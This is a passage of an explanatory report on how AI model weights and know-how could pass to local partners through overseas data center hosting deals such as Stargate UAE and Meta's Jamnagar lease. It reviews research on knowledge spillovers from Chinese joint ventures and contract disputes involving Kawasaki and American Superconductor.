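# Risk of model weight and know-how transfer through overseas hosting partnerships

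## What does an AI lab place in a partner's hands when it hosts models abroad?

In an overseas hosting partnership, an AI lab runs its models in a data center outside its home country that a local company builds, owns or helps to operate. The local company is the hosting partner, and the country where the data center is located, and whose law applies to it, is the host state. Since May 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Meta have announced such projects in the Gulf, Europe and India. Some have since stalled or changed hands.

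AI labs host models abroad for mostly ordinary reasons. AI data centers need a great deal of electricity and land, and George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's program for projects in other countries, cited both in explaining the company's interest in Canada, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (2026). India offers a 20-year tax holiday and very low building costs. According to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, India's new data centers will mainly serve users elsewhere because domestic demand lags behind. Local data rules can also encourage labs to host abroad. India's central bank requires companies to store payment data only in India, as Lakshmi T notes in *Explained* (2026), so an Indian bank has a reason to prefer a foreign model that runs inside the country.

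### Weights, methods and skills

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model may have a trillion of them, which at one byte each take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model without its developer. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so a company can download them and run the models on its own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models' answers.

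Training produces a model by running enormous amounts of data through machines that repeatedly adjust the model's weights to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. When a clerk in Mumbai asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarize a contract, the machines produce the summary through inference, which doesn't change the weights.

Training methods are the code, data choices, settings and procedures a lab uses to produce a model. They include the share of computer code in the training data and how quickly the adjustments to the model shrink toward the end of a training run. A rival who knew all of these choices could skip many failed experiments, even though each one looks minor. Operating expertise is the practical skill of building a large AI cluster and keeping it running. It includes noticing that one faulty chip among tens of thousands is slowing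 down the rest, and replacing it before the job fails.

Know-how consists of training methods and operating expertise, and much of it is in people's heads rather than in documents. Someone can copy a model's weights all at once, but that model will become outdated. Know-how usually spreads slowly, as people work side by side, and it also helps whoever has it build or run the next model.

In the study of foreign investment, technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge from one firm to another, whether or not the firms agreed to it. A lab transfers technology by agreement when its engineers teach a partner's technicians to run liquid-cooled racks of chips. If one of those technicians later uses the same skill on a cluster for another customer, the knowledge moves again, perhaps without the lab's consent. A joint venture, in this field, is a company that a foreign firm and a local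 firm own together, such as SAIC Volkswagen, which the German carmaker Volkswagen owns with the Chinese carmaker SAIC.

### Four roles at one site

A hosting partner's access depends on its role. The owner of the land and building controls the doors, electricity, cooling and cables that enter the site. The owner of the chips decides on repairs, resale and what happens to the chips when the contract ends. The operator keeps everything working. The tenant is the company whose work runs there. One company can fill all four roles, as Google does at many of its own data centers, or four companies can split them.

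"Operator" is the most ambiguous of these terms because it covers two jobs. An operator may run the building (power, cooling and guards), the machines (installing software and holding the administrator accounts), or both. A contract can give the two jobs to different companies, and press announcements rarely make clear which company does which.

Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi, divides building and operation among several companies. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the official account on the UAE president's website (mohamedbinzayed.ae), the Emirati AI company G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it. In a statement in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick promised that American companies would operate the data centers on the wider campus.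 That promise does not necessarily cover the buildings' power and cooling. Staff from Khazna, the G42 data center company developing the site, may well end up running those systems.

Ownership of the chips is less certain. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user. Epoch AI hedges because reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire the chips.

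In a simpler deal, Meta is leasing a 168-megawatt data center in Jamnagar, in the Indian state of Gujarat, from Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate. Reliance will build and run the site, and Meta will pay the full cost of its power and water, as Constantin reported in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (2026). This is a first phase, with an option to expand. It is unclear who will own the chips. Tenants who lease a whole data center often install their own servers, and if Meta does so, Reliance will own the building but not the machines inside it.

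Anthropic, by contrast, serves Claude to Indian customers through Bedrock, the AI model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in AWS's India region. Lakshmi T explains that Anthropic rents this cloud capacity and owns no data center in India. The company with the most direct access to the machines is therefore another American firm.

| Role | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Meta at Jamnagar, India | Claude in AWS's India region |
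|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | G42 builds, through Khazna | Reliance builds and leases out | AWS, or a landlord of AWS |
| Chips | Probably G42 | Unclear; possibly Meta | AWS |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Reliance runs the site; control of the machines unclear | AWS |
| Tenant | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic, through AWS's service |
| Local firm's part | Large: building, probably chips | Building and site services | No named partner |

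### Stargate UAE: large on paper, not yet in service

The industry measures these sites by electrical power. On May 15, 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42 in a consortium with US partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt part of the campus, and promised its first 200 megawatts for 2026. By comparison, all the data centers in neighboring Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to official Saudi figures in Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026).

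Workers began clearing the land in June 2025, and a satellite image from that November shows two partly finished buildings. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that backs G42, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). The project narrowly missed that date. On December 8, 2026 Nagraj reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) that the two buildings were complete. They are now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before regular work begins (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Khazna is also preparing for the next phase of construction.

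In early December 2026, the best-known site of this type was probably not yet running OpenAI's models for customers. Most of G42's opportunity to learn or obtain anything there is still to come.

The opportunity is large. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will supply as much computing power as 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $7.6 billion. It projects that the full gigawatt will supply the equivalent of about 2 million H100s and cost $37.9 billion, with a median date of January 2028. These figures are projections, and the latest satellite image behind them is more than a year old. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put the cost of the gigawatt lower, at $30 billion.

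Reuters' sources said in September 2026 that the UAE would probably spread the other 4 gigawatts of the campus over several locations after Iranian strikes on data centers in the Gulf. They said the first phase was continuing, with some changes to protect it from air attack. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, there will be more buildings to guard and more local crews to run them, and OpenAI or any other tenant would have to assess each site separately.

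### Other sites, including those that fell through

OpenAI's European projects have gone worse. In 2025 it announced Stargate Norway, a 230-megawatt data center planned for Narvik, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the data center company Nscale would design and build the site and own it through a 50/50 joint venture with the Norwegian investor Aker. OpenAI would be one of the first customers.

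By April 2026 the main tenant was no longer the one named in the 2025 announcement, and quite possibly neither was the owner. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not concluded a contract with Nscale, and that Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 additional chips at the site, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. OpenAI planned to lease the capacity from Microsoft instead, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. The joint venture also changed, and ICTbusiness' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway* notes that Nscale now manages the project alone.

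In the same month, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, which was to start with 8,000 Nvidia chips in the north east of England and grow to 31,000. The company said it would go ahead when regulation and the cost of energy allowed. It was also reining in its spending before a planned stock market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Industrial electricity in Britain costs roughly four times as much as in the United States or Norway, so the company's explanation is believable. Microsoft left a British AI data center project in October over delays in getting electricity, according to Patrizio's *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (2026).

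OpenAI has also announced a project in Argentina, which W.Media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026) lists alongside those in the UAE, Britain and Norway. In Canada, OpenAI was still only looking at partnerships in September 2026.

In Saudi Arabia the main partner is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. In November 2025 Elon Musk's lab xAI announced a framework agreement with Humain to "design, build, and operate" data centers together (xAI, *Grok goes Global with KSA*, 2025). Musk spoke of a 500-megawatt site with Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). That is more than the country's total data center capacity at the start of 2026. The first phase is 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in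 Saudi Arabia* (2025).

If xAI and Humain carry out that wording, their staff would work together on the machines and the design, and the partner would see much more than a landlord does. It is hard to tell whether they will. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia in October 2026, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. The 50 megawatts match xAI's first phase, which may be a coincidence. Humain is aiming for far more, 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and over 6 by 2034, and is seeking outside investors to help pay for it.

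### Why the workload matters

A lab that uses a site only for inference has to send it the finished weights and the software that serves them. The weights sit in storage and, once service begins, in the chips' memory. A busy site runs many copies of the same model because each copy can handle only a limited number of requests. The lab can keep its training methods, training data and records of failed experiments at home, since inference doesn't require them.

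Training puts far more on the site, because the training code has to be there and the data has to pass through the machines. The lab also regularly saves a checkpoint, an intermediate copy of the model, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Besides the current weights, a checkpoint usually contains the running statistics that the training procedure keeps for each weight. Someone with a full checkpoint, the code and the data could resume the training where the lab left off. Technicians who help with a large training run also learn more about operations, because they see problems that smaller clusters never produce. Thousands of chips work in step on one job, and a single failure can hold up all of them.

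Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, much of the computing is inference. A lab short of chips could run that part at a site it had described as an inference site, which would then also hold versions of the model that the lab had not yet released.

The launch statement for Stargate UAE mentions "low latency inferencing", which means quick answers for nearby users, and Larry Ellison of Oracle talked of connecting every UAE government agency to the most advanced models. Both suggest the site will be used for inference. But Bloomberg describes the Stargate program as a whole as a plan for capacity to run and train models, and a gigawatt is enough for either. It is safest to assume that finished weights will be on the site once it opens, and that training code and checkpoints might follow.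 Claude in India is a clearer case because the service there is inference inside the country.

### Few of these deals are joint ventures

Few of these deals are legally joint ventures, though commentators often use the term loosely. Meta's contract at Jamnagar is a lease. Anthropic's models run on rented cloud capacity. xAI and Humain have a framework agreement, a document that sets general terms and leaves the details to later contracts. The companies behind Stargate UAE call it a partnership. Reuters describes Stargate itself as a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, without G42.

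Two of the partnerships involve real joint ventures, but neither gave a local firm a share in a lab's secret models. Meta and Reliance formed theirs to bring Meta's open models, whose weights Meta already gives away, to Indian businesses. The Narvik company was a 50/50 venture between Nscale and Aker, and OpenAI was only a prospective customer.

A partner's formal ownership is also a poor guide to who controls it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times. The company that builds OpenAI's data center and the UAE's security apparatus therefore answer, at least in part, to the same man. The Saudi state owns Humain through its sovereign fund. In Gujarat, by contrast, Meta's landlord is a private conglomerate with shareholders and a large business of its own to protect.

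Even G42's ownership may change. In September 2026 Hancock reported that G42 executives had held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake, partly to secure the company's supply of advanced chips after 2027, when its freedom to buy them without an export license ends. A sale would make the hosting partner American-owned, but the building would still be in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law, and many of the same people would presumably still work there.

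## How much did joint ventures teach their local partners?

AI hosting partnerships are too new for anyone to have measured what the local company learns from them. Researchers have measured this for joint ventures, mostly in China, where for decades foreign firms in many industries had to form one with a Chinese company to enter the market. The most detailed study, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025), traced particular strengths of foreign carmakers into the models that their Chinese partners built on their own. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, meaning that one firm learns from another without buying or licensing the knowledge.

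### Technology in exchange for a market

The policy began by accident when Thomas Murphy, the chief executive of General Motors, suggested a joint venture during a company delegation's visit to China in October 1978. Bai and colleagues recount that the concept was unfamiliar to the Chinese hosts, but that Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, backed it. GM's board then vetoed the investment, and the company stayed out of China until 1997.

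American Motors set up the first car venture in Beijing in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in Shanghai a year later. Their Chinese partners learned little at first. The factories mostly assembled imported kits, often for outdated models, because China charged import duties of 180% or more on finished cars and much less on parts. In 1994 the government rewrote the rules to force more learning. It capped the foreign share of a car venture at 50%, required research centers for product development, banned kit assembly and rewarded the use of local parts.

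When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it had to stop openly demanding technology as a condition of entry, and it dropped the joint venture requirement in many industries. Many foreign firms then chose to invest without a local partner. Joint ventures fell from 63% of foreign investment in China in 1997 to 21% in 2012, according to official figures in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018). Pressure to transfer technology continued less openly. Bai and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the American Chamber of Commerce in which 21% of 434 companies in China had faced such pressure, including 44% of those in aerospace. China kept its cap on foreign ownership in car manufacturing until 2022.

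### Following a strength from the venture to the partner

Bai and colleagues used annual surveys of recent car buyers in more than 50 Chinese cities, conducted by the market research firm J.D. Power from 2001 to 2014. The surveys covered car models that made up over 90% of sales. Owners listed the faults they found in the first 90 days and, in a separate survey, rated about 100 features. The answers fall into 19 dimensions of quality, such as the engine, the seats and fuel economy.

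In 2001, the models that Chinese carmakers built on their own had 65% more faults than models from joint ventures. By 2014 the gap was 33%. The faults per 100 cars also differ between Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner and those without one:

| Who built the model | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese partners in joint ventures, on their own | 485 | 123 |
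| Chinese carmakers with no foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

The partners started with the worst cars and finished slightly ahead of their independent Chinese rivals, but the table can't establish that the joint ventures caused this. All the partners were state-owned, so they may have improved for reasons unrelated to the ventures, and a firm that starts far behind has more room to catch up. A before-and-after comparison is also impossible, because the partners had no passenger car brands of their own until after they had formed the ventures.

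The researchers therefore checked whether local partners' own cars shared the particular strengths of their ventures' cars. BMW's venture with the Chinese carmaker Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) makes fuel-efficient cars. If partners learn from their ventures, Brilliance's own models should have unusually good engines and FAW's own models unusually good fuel economy. A subsidy or a better workforce might raise all of a company's scores, but it is hard to see why either would improve engines at one firm and fuel economy at the other.

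To test this, they first calculated each model's relative strengths:

relative strength = score on one dimension − the model's overall quality that year − the usual score on that dimension for that type of car that year

A positive result for the engine means that the engine is better than the rest of the car would suggest, after allowing for patterns such as all large SUVs having powerful engines. Controlling for overall quality also removes the concern that foreign firms simply picked the best partners.

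They then paired every model from a Chinese carmaker with every joint venture model on sale in the same year. This gave 13,946 distinct pairs, and in 723 of them the Chinese carmaker was a partner in the venture. They wanted to know whether strengths matched more closely in those 723 pairs.

Local partners' own cars somewhat resembled those of their joint ventures. Where a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher on some dimension, its partner's own model of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher than models from other Chinese carmakers. That is a small number, but the corresponding figure for two models of the same type from the same joint venture is only 0.584. The partner's cars therefore showed about 17% of the resemblance found inside the venture itself. For ventures formed before 2000, the share was 28%.

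The history of the early ventures makes it unlikely that the resemblance arose because foreign firms chose partners who were already good at the same things. In 1978 a Chinese minister flew to Germany hoping to sign up Daimler-Benz, saw that the streets were full of Volkswagens, and made an unplanned trip to Volkswagen's headquarters that led to the Shanghai venture. The local partners then had almost no experience with passenger cars, so there were few strengths to select for. Yet the spillover appears only among ventures that began before 2000.

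Bai and colleagues also found that the cars mostly did not compete for the same buyers. They then checked whether partners were relying on the foreign brand's reputation. In consumer surveys, 74% of people knew of the tie between BMW and Brilliance and only 7% knew of the one between Peugeot's parent company PSA and Changan, but partners with better-known ties did not resemble each other more closely. Factories in the same province resembled each other most, though the effect also held across provinces.

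The result is fairly solid. When the researchers randomly assigned carmakers to ventures 300 times, about 8% of the assignments produced an effect as large as the real one. That share is partly due to China's limited number of carmakers, because random assignments often reproduced real partnerships.

Learning also took a long time. The resemblance was clearest after more than ten years of partnership, and there was no sign of it in ventures younger than five years.

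### What the 8.3% measures

The study's best-known figure, 8.3%, is easy to misread. It is a share of the drop in faults in the partners' own models, which had 498 faults per 100 cars in 2001 and 375 fewer by 2014. Joint venture models averaged 179 faults over the whole period, 319 below the partners' starting point. Multiplying that gap by 0.098 gives 31 faults, which is 8.3% of the 375-fault drop.

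The 8.3% is therefore the share of the partners' improvement that came from the ownership tie, not a rise in the quality of their cars. The June 2024 draft describes it as a share in the abstract but as a rise in quality in the introduction, while the published version's abstract gives only the share. A drop of 31 faults from the original 498 would be about 6%. An earlier draft, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023), instead estimated a quality gain of 3.8% to 12.7% between 2007 and 2014, compared with what unrestricted foreign investment would have brought.

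The 0.098 measures how far a partner picked up its venture's particular strengths. The calculation assumes that the partner closed the gap in overall quality at the same rate. This is plausible, but the method can't check it because its first step removes overall quality.

The 8.3% also excludes anything that every Chinese carmaker learned because Volkswagen and Toyota were in the country, since the study compares partners with other Chinese firms. It mostly excludes lower production costs too. Duarte, summarizing the study for Harvard's Center for International Development, calls the gains from the policy relatively modest. That is fair for what the partnership added, but it doesn't mean that Chinese carmakers learned little from foreign ones.

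### People and suppliers carried the knowledge

Some of the knowledge moved when employees changed jobs. Bai and colleagues collected the job histories of 52,898 people in the Chinese car industry from LinkedIn and found 617 who had moved from a joint venture to a Chinese carmaker. About 27% of them went to the venture's own partner, compared with about 9% if they had moved at random. Firms that exchanged more workers also had more similar strengths, although this link was weaker for carmakers with no stake in the venture.

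Know-how also spread through shared suppliers. A parts maker that has learned to meet a German firm's standards for one customer can meet them for the next. A joint venture's model and its partner's own model shared 12 suppliers on average, compared with 5.4 for models from unconnected firms. The extra movement of workers accounts for an estimated 34% of the spillover and the shared suppliers for 14%, leaving about half with no identified channel. Neither figure proves cause, since firms that were becoming more alike for some other reason might also have swapped more staff. The data on workers also come from LinkedIn, which covers only some of them.

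Partners probably also learned by watching the joint venture. Spillovers grew with the venture's total past production but did not depend on how many cars the partner had built on its own. This suggests that the partner was absorbing the venture's way of working rather than learning from its own practice.

Formal deals, by contrast, explain almost none of the learning. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licenses in the Chinese car industry between 2001 and 2019, only 27 came from a joint venture. The records leave out what a foreign parent licensed to its own venture, but that transfer comes before any from the venture to its local partner. Studies that measure technology transfer through patents and licenses can therefore miss much of it. One example is Xiao Ma and Yiran Zhang's work on more than 270,000 firms with foreign investors, described by ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank. In the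 car industry, their measure would have missed nearly all of the learning that Bai and colleagues found.

The partners mainly learned design and assembly skills from their ventures, rather than simply copying features. Such skills are hard to write down and therefore hard to license. The researchers looked at nine technologies that were new to China at the time, including stability control and hill-start assist, and found no sign that partners adopted the same ones as their ventures. Carmakers can buy most such features from suppliers. For the three that demand more engineering skill (turbocharged engines, direct fuel injection and dual-clutch transmissions), the estimates pointed toward spillovers but were not statistically significant.

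### Beyond cars: partners and their neighbors

Cars are only one industry, and an unusual one because the government chose so many of the partners. *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019) covers all of Chinese manufacturing from 1998 to 2007, with data on more than 130,000 firms. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the joint venture from the Chinese company that co-owns it. They point out that a foreign investor has every reason to teach the venture, because it wants the venture to do well, but little reason to teach the co-owner. The co-owner can still learn by observing the venture, or simply take its technology.

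Foreign investors choose partners that are already larger, more productive and more inventive than other firms, so simply comparing partners with other firms would overstate the effect of joint ventures. Jiang and colleagues instead measured how each partner changed after its venture began and compared that with the change at firms that never had one. The future partners had not been pulling ahead in the years before their ventures. Afterward their productivity, meaning what they produced from a given amount of labor and capital, rose by 7.3%. The estimated gain was 15% with a newer statistical method that allows the effect to differ between firms and years. Patent applications rose by about 5%, from a base of less than half an application a year per partner.

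Partners of American firms gained about 13% in productivity, roughly twice as much as partners of other investors, although the estimate is imprecise. Local partners seem to have learned more from more advanced foreign firms.

Other Chinese firms in the same industry also gained. Where joint ventures' share of an industry's sales was 10 percentage points higher, these firms' productivity was about 9% higher before China joined the WTO and about 15% higher afterward. Jiang and colleagues suggest that knowledge may have spread informally, such as when employees of different firms talked at restaurants and conferences. They roughly estimate that these spillovers explain about 5% of productivity growth over the decade, because joint ventures made up only 4% to 5% of sales on average.

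Spillovers grew just as China stopped requiring joint ventures. Jiang and colleagues think this is because WTO membership made China's future policy more predictable, so foreign firms were more willing to bring their best technology. A company coerced into a partnership can comply and still withhold technology, as the kit assemblers of the 1980s did.

*The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect with a smaller sample. The study matched 176 Chinese firms that formed a first joint venture with 692 similar firms that never did. Four years later, the local partners' sales were 27% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their exports had risen too. Their patents had also shifted toward the technical fields where the foreign partner held patents. This shift is the study's best evidence that technology was involved, because a venture can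 raise a partner's sales in other ways, such as by giving it money to expand.

### Did American firms transfer too much?

A firm that forms a joint venture weighs the profit against the risk of training a competitor, but it has no reason to consider how that competitor will affect other firms in its own country. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) quotes a former Tesla executive on this point: "In this game, one American company gets to win."

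Choi and colleagues looked for harm to American firms in company accounts from 1999 to 2012. For each additional percentage point of foreign investment in a Chinese industry, Chinese firms in that industry grew 0.09 percentage points more over the period, and American firms in the same industry grew 0.11 points less. Cause could run the other way, since struggling American industries may have been the ones that moved to China. But the estimated effects were larger when the researchers also used the pattern of Korean and Japanese investment in India, which should reflect which industries were moving abroad in general rather than conditions in America or China.

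They then built a model of the two economies to estimate what would have happened without joint ventures. Each industry has a leading firm and a smaller rival in each country, and a joint venture raises the rate at which the Chinese leader catches up with the American one from 2.4% to 15.4%. In the model, if the United States had banned new ventures in 1999, Americans would have been better off by the equivalent of a permanent 1.2% rise in consumption, and Chinese people worse off by 10.3%. The leading American firms would have lost 22% of their profits, while their smaller American rivals would have gained 4.9%. American wages would have risen by 2.9%.

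A ban starting in 2025 would instead make Americans 0.67% worse off, because Chinese firms have caught up enough that there is less know-how left to leak, while Americans would still lose valuable business. A ban also does harm in a version of the model where the leading firms must compensate their American rivals for the damage their ventures cause, because these firms then form far fewer ventures and the remaining ones are worth keeping.

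These results come from a model and depend heavily on two of its assumptions. The model has only two countries, so a Chinese firm that can't find an American partner can't turn to a Japanese one. Choi and colleagues reply that American restraint might have made Japanese firms less hurried too, which is possible but untested. They also set the catch-up rate so that partners' sales grow in the model as they did in reality. If some of that growth came from money or contacts, the model overstates how much technology leaked.

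An earlier and broader model supports the same conclusion. *Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) treated know-how as capital that a firm can use in many places at once, and assumed that foreign firms handed some of it over in return for access to China. The model fitted actual investment flows much better with this policy than without it. In the model, the policy produced large gains for China and losses for the countries investing there. A Minneapolis Fed digest of the research (2013) noted that the policy may also explain why those countries invested so little in China. A companion paper, *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015), estimated that by 2010 Chinese firms had obtained more than half of the technology they owned from foreign firms.

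### Did the partners stop inventing for themselves?

A partner that profits from Volkswagen's designs may see little reason to develop its own. In a 2018 article on Chinese carmakers, subtitled "A Chinese Industrial Policy That Backfired", Howell argued that joint ventures could weaken a partner's own innovation. Jiang and colleagues cite the article as a useful case study but doubt that one industry is representative of the rest.

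The history of the car industry gives Howell's argument some support. Before 2000 most local partners relied on their ventures for passenger cars and had few brands of their own. Shanghai's state carmaker, SAIC, launched its Roewe brand in 2006, 22 years after its venture with Volkswagen began. Managers of state-owned carmakers cared more about meeting production and sales targets than about building technical ability, according to Bai and colleagues. In 2001–2003 the partners' own cars had far more faults than those of Chinese firms without a foreign partner.

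The patent figures point the other way, since partners applied for more patents after forming a venture, but the two findings are compatible. In the model of Choi and colleagues, leading Chinese firms do less of their own research when joint ventures are available, because they can learn from a partner instead, and they still end up more productive. Also in the model, if America had banned the ventures, Chinese firms would have done more research, but not enough to make up for the lost learning.

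State ownership may explain much of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues found that partners gained less the larger the government's stake in them, and every Chinese partner in the car study was state-owned. Taken literally, the Jiang estimates imply that a partner with no state ownership gained about 10% in productivity and that a wholly state-owned one lost productivity, though they are too rough to reliably show the size of that loss.

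### Why the results differ

The estimates range from 8.3% to more than half, mainly because the researchers measured different things. Bai and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in partners' cars came from the partnership itself, beyond what every Chinese carmaker could pick up. Holmes and colleagues looked at the whole economy and estimated how much of its technology came from abroad by any route. Both estimates could be right, because a country can get most of its technology from abroad while the official partners get only a little more of it than everyone else.

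How well each study measures learning also depends on the outcome it uses. Car faults are a close measure of technical ability, but they cover only one industry. Productivity and sales data cover thousands of firms, but some of the 7.3% and the 27% may not reflect learning, because both outcomes also respond to money, prices and political favor. The car study deserves the most weight on what a partner learns because it is a partner, and it found a modest amount of learning over about a decade.

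That answer covers only the effect of the partnership, and a foreign firm does not avoid spillovers by refusing to partner. When Choi and colleagues measured spillovers to other Chinese firms, they counted wholly foreign-owned companies together with joint ventures, because both can pass on knowledge.

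## Did contracts stop partners from using what they learned?

A contract can limit what a partner does with what it learns, though it can't stop the partner from learning. In four well-documented disputes, those limits did little to prevent the harm. Arm regained control of its Chinese venture after about two years. American Superconductor recovered about a tenth of its losses after seven years. In the UAE case, three former managers of the US contractor CyberPoint paid penalties to the US government after almost six years. Kawasaki threatened to sue over China's high-speed trains but backed down.

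These cases can't show how often contracts fail, because a dispute is more likely to become public than a partner's years of compliance with its license. Some disputes also stay hidden. American Superconductor and its customer Sinovel agreed to keep their 2018 settlement confidential, and outsiders can read it only because American Superconductor, as a listed company, had to file it with the US securities regulator. Undetected breaches make failure look rarer than it is, since a firm can't complain about a use it never discovers. The cases are better evidence of how contracts fail and how much a remedy is worth by the time it comes.

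### Kawasaki and China's high-speed trains

In 2004 Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which makes Japan's bullet trains, transferred the technology for a 200-km/h train to China. Its partner Sifang, part of the state-owned train maker CSR, built the train there as the CRH2, according to *Rail Patents 'Do Not Violate IPR'*, an article on the website of China's patent office (CNIPA).

China's railway ministry wanted Chinese manufacturers to stop depending on foreign firms. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High-Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* describes the conditions for bidders, who had to sign technology transfer agreements with Chinese manufacturers and hand over all their key technology. The finished trains had to carry a Chinese trademark. The State Council, China's cabinet, also required the foreign firms to hand over later improvements. These firms could offer training and technical help,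 but the Chinese companies eventually had to manage without it.

Kawasaki's license is not public, so outsiders know its limits mainly from the company's later complaints. Kawasaki feared that China would claim Japanese technology as its own in other countries. By mid-2011, when the Beijing–Shanghai line opened, the Chinese side had applied for patents on train assembly, hulls and bogies (the wheeled frames under the cars) in the United States, Brazil, Europe, Russia and Japan. Kawasaki's chairman, Tadaharu Ohashi, said the company would take legal action if the filings violated the intellectual property clauses in its agreements, according to China Economic Review's *China denies Japanese rail patent infringement claims*.

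The two sides disagreed about whose trains these were. The Chinese side said CSR had developed its faster trains itself, including the CRH380A, designed for 380 km/h. A railway ministry spokesman called Chinese technology far superior to Japan's (*China claims its rail tech superior to Japan's*, The Japan Times, 2011), and a vice-minister of science dismissed the copying claims as "nonsense" (*IPR Fears Won't Derail Bullet Train Exports*, CNIPA). But *China Buys Kawasaki Heavy Ind. Bullet Trains* (Railway News, 2009) had described a $6.6 billion order from Sifang for 140 trains, running at up to 350 km/h, that used Kawasaki's technology under license. Both accounts may be partly true. Sifang's engineers could have changed much of a train that began as Kawasaki's, and a court would have had to decide how much of the original was left.

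Kawasaki planned to sue its former junior partner for patent infringement but backed down, according to Fortune's *Did China Steal Japan's High-Speed Train* (2013). By then the partnership had ended, and Kawasaki said it deeply regretted the partnership. Nine years after the transfer, it had no publicly known remedy. A lawsuit in China would have set Kawasaki against a manufacturer owned by the state, which also bought the trains and wrote the bidding rules.

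Even a strictly enforced license might not have saved Kawasaki's position in China. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021) reports that procurement rules increasingly penalized foreign bids and that the government heavily subsidized local firms. CRRC, which the government created by merging CSR with another state-owned train maker, has about 95% of China's high-speed rail market.

### American Superconductor and Sinovel

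Between 2007 and 2011 American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, signed contracts to supply the Beijing wind turbine maker Sinovel with components and control software. The two companies also did joint development work, according to AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018), which contains their settlement. By March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had agreed to buy over $700 million more, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*.

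According to GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018), Sinovel provided three-quarters of AMSC's revenue, and AMSC's chief executive, Daniel McGahn, regarded theft as a big risk of doing business in China. AMSC relied on encryption and was fairly sure that nobody at Sinovel could crack it. It kept the source code for its main power control software, the human-readable version that engineers need to change a program, on a computer in Wisconsin.

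Two Sinovel employees instead recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who headed automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. The indictment alleged that Sinovel offered him a contract worth $1.7 million, which roughly doubled his salary. On March 7, 2011, he secretly downloaded the source code from Wisconsin to Austria. AMSC said he also wrote a modification that bypassed its encryption, according to Space War's *US wind firm presses theft charge against China rival*. Sinovel then stopped accepting AMSC's deliveries and paying its bills, and installed the copied software in turbines as far away as Massachusetts.

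AMSC's revenue fell from more than $100 million in one quarter to $9 million in the next. It lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

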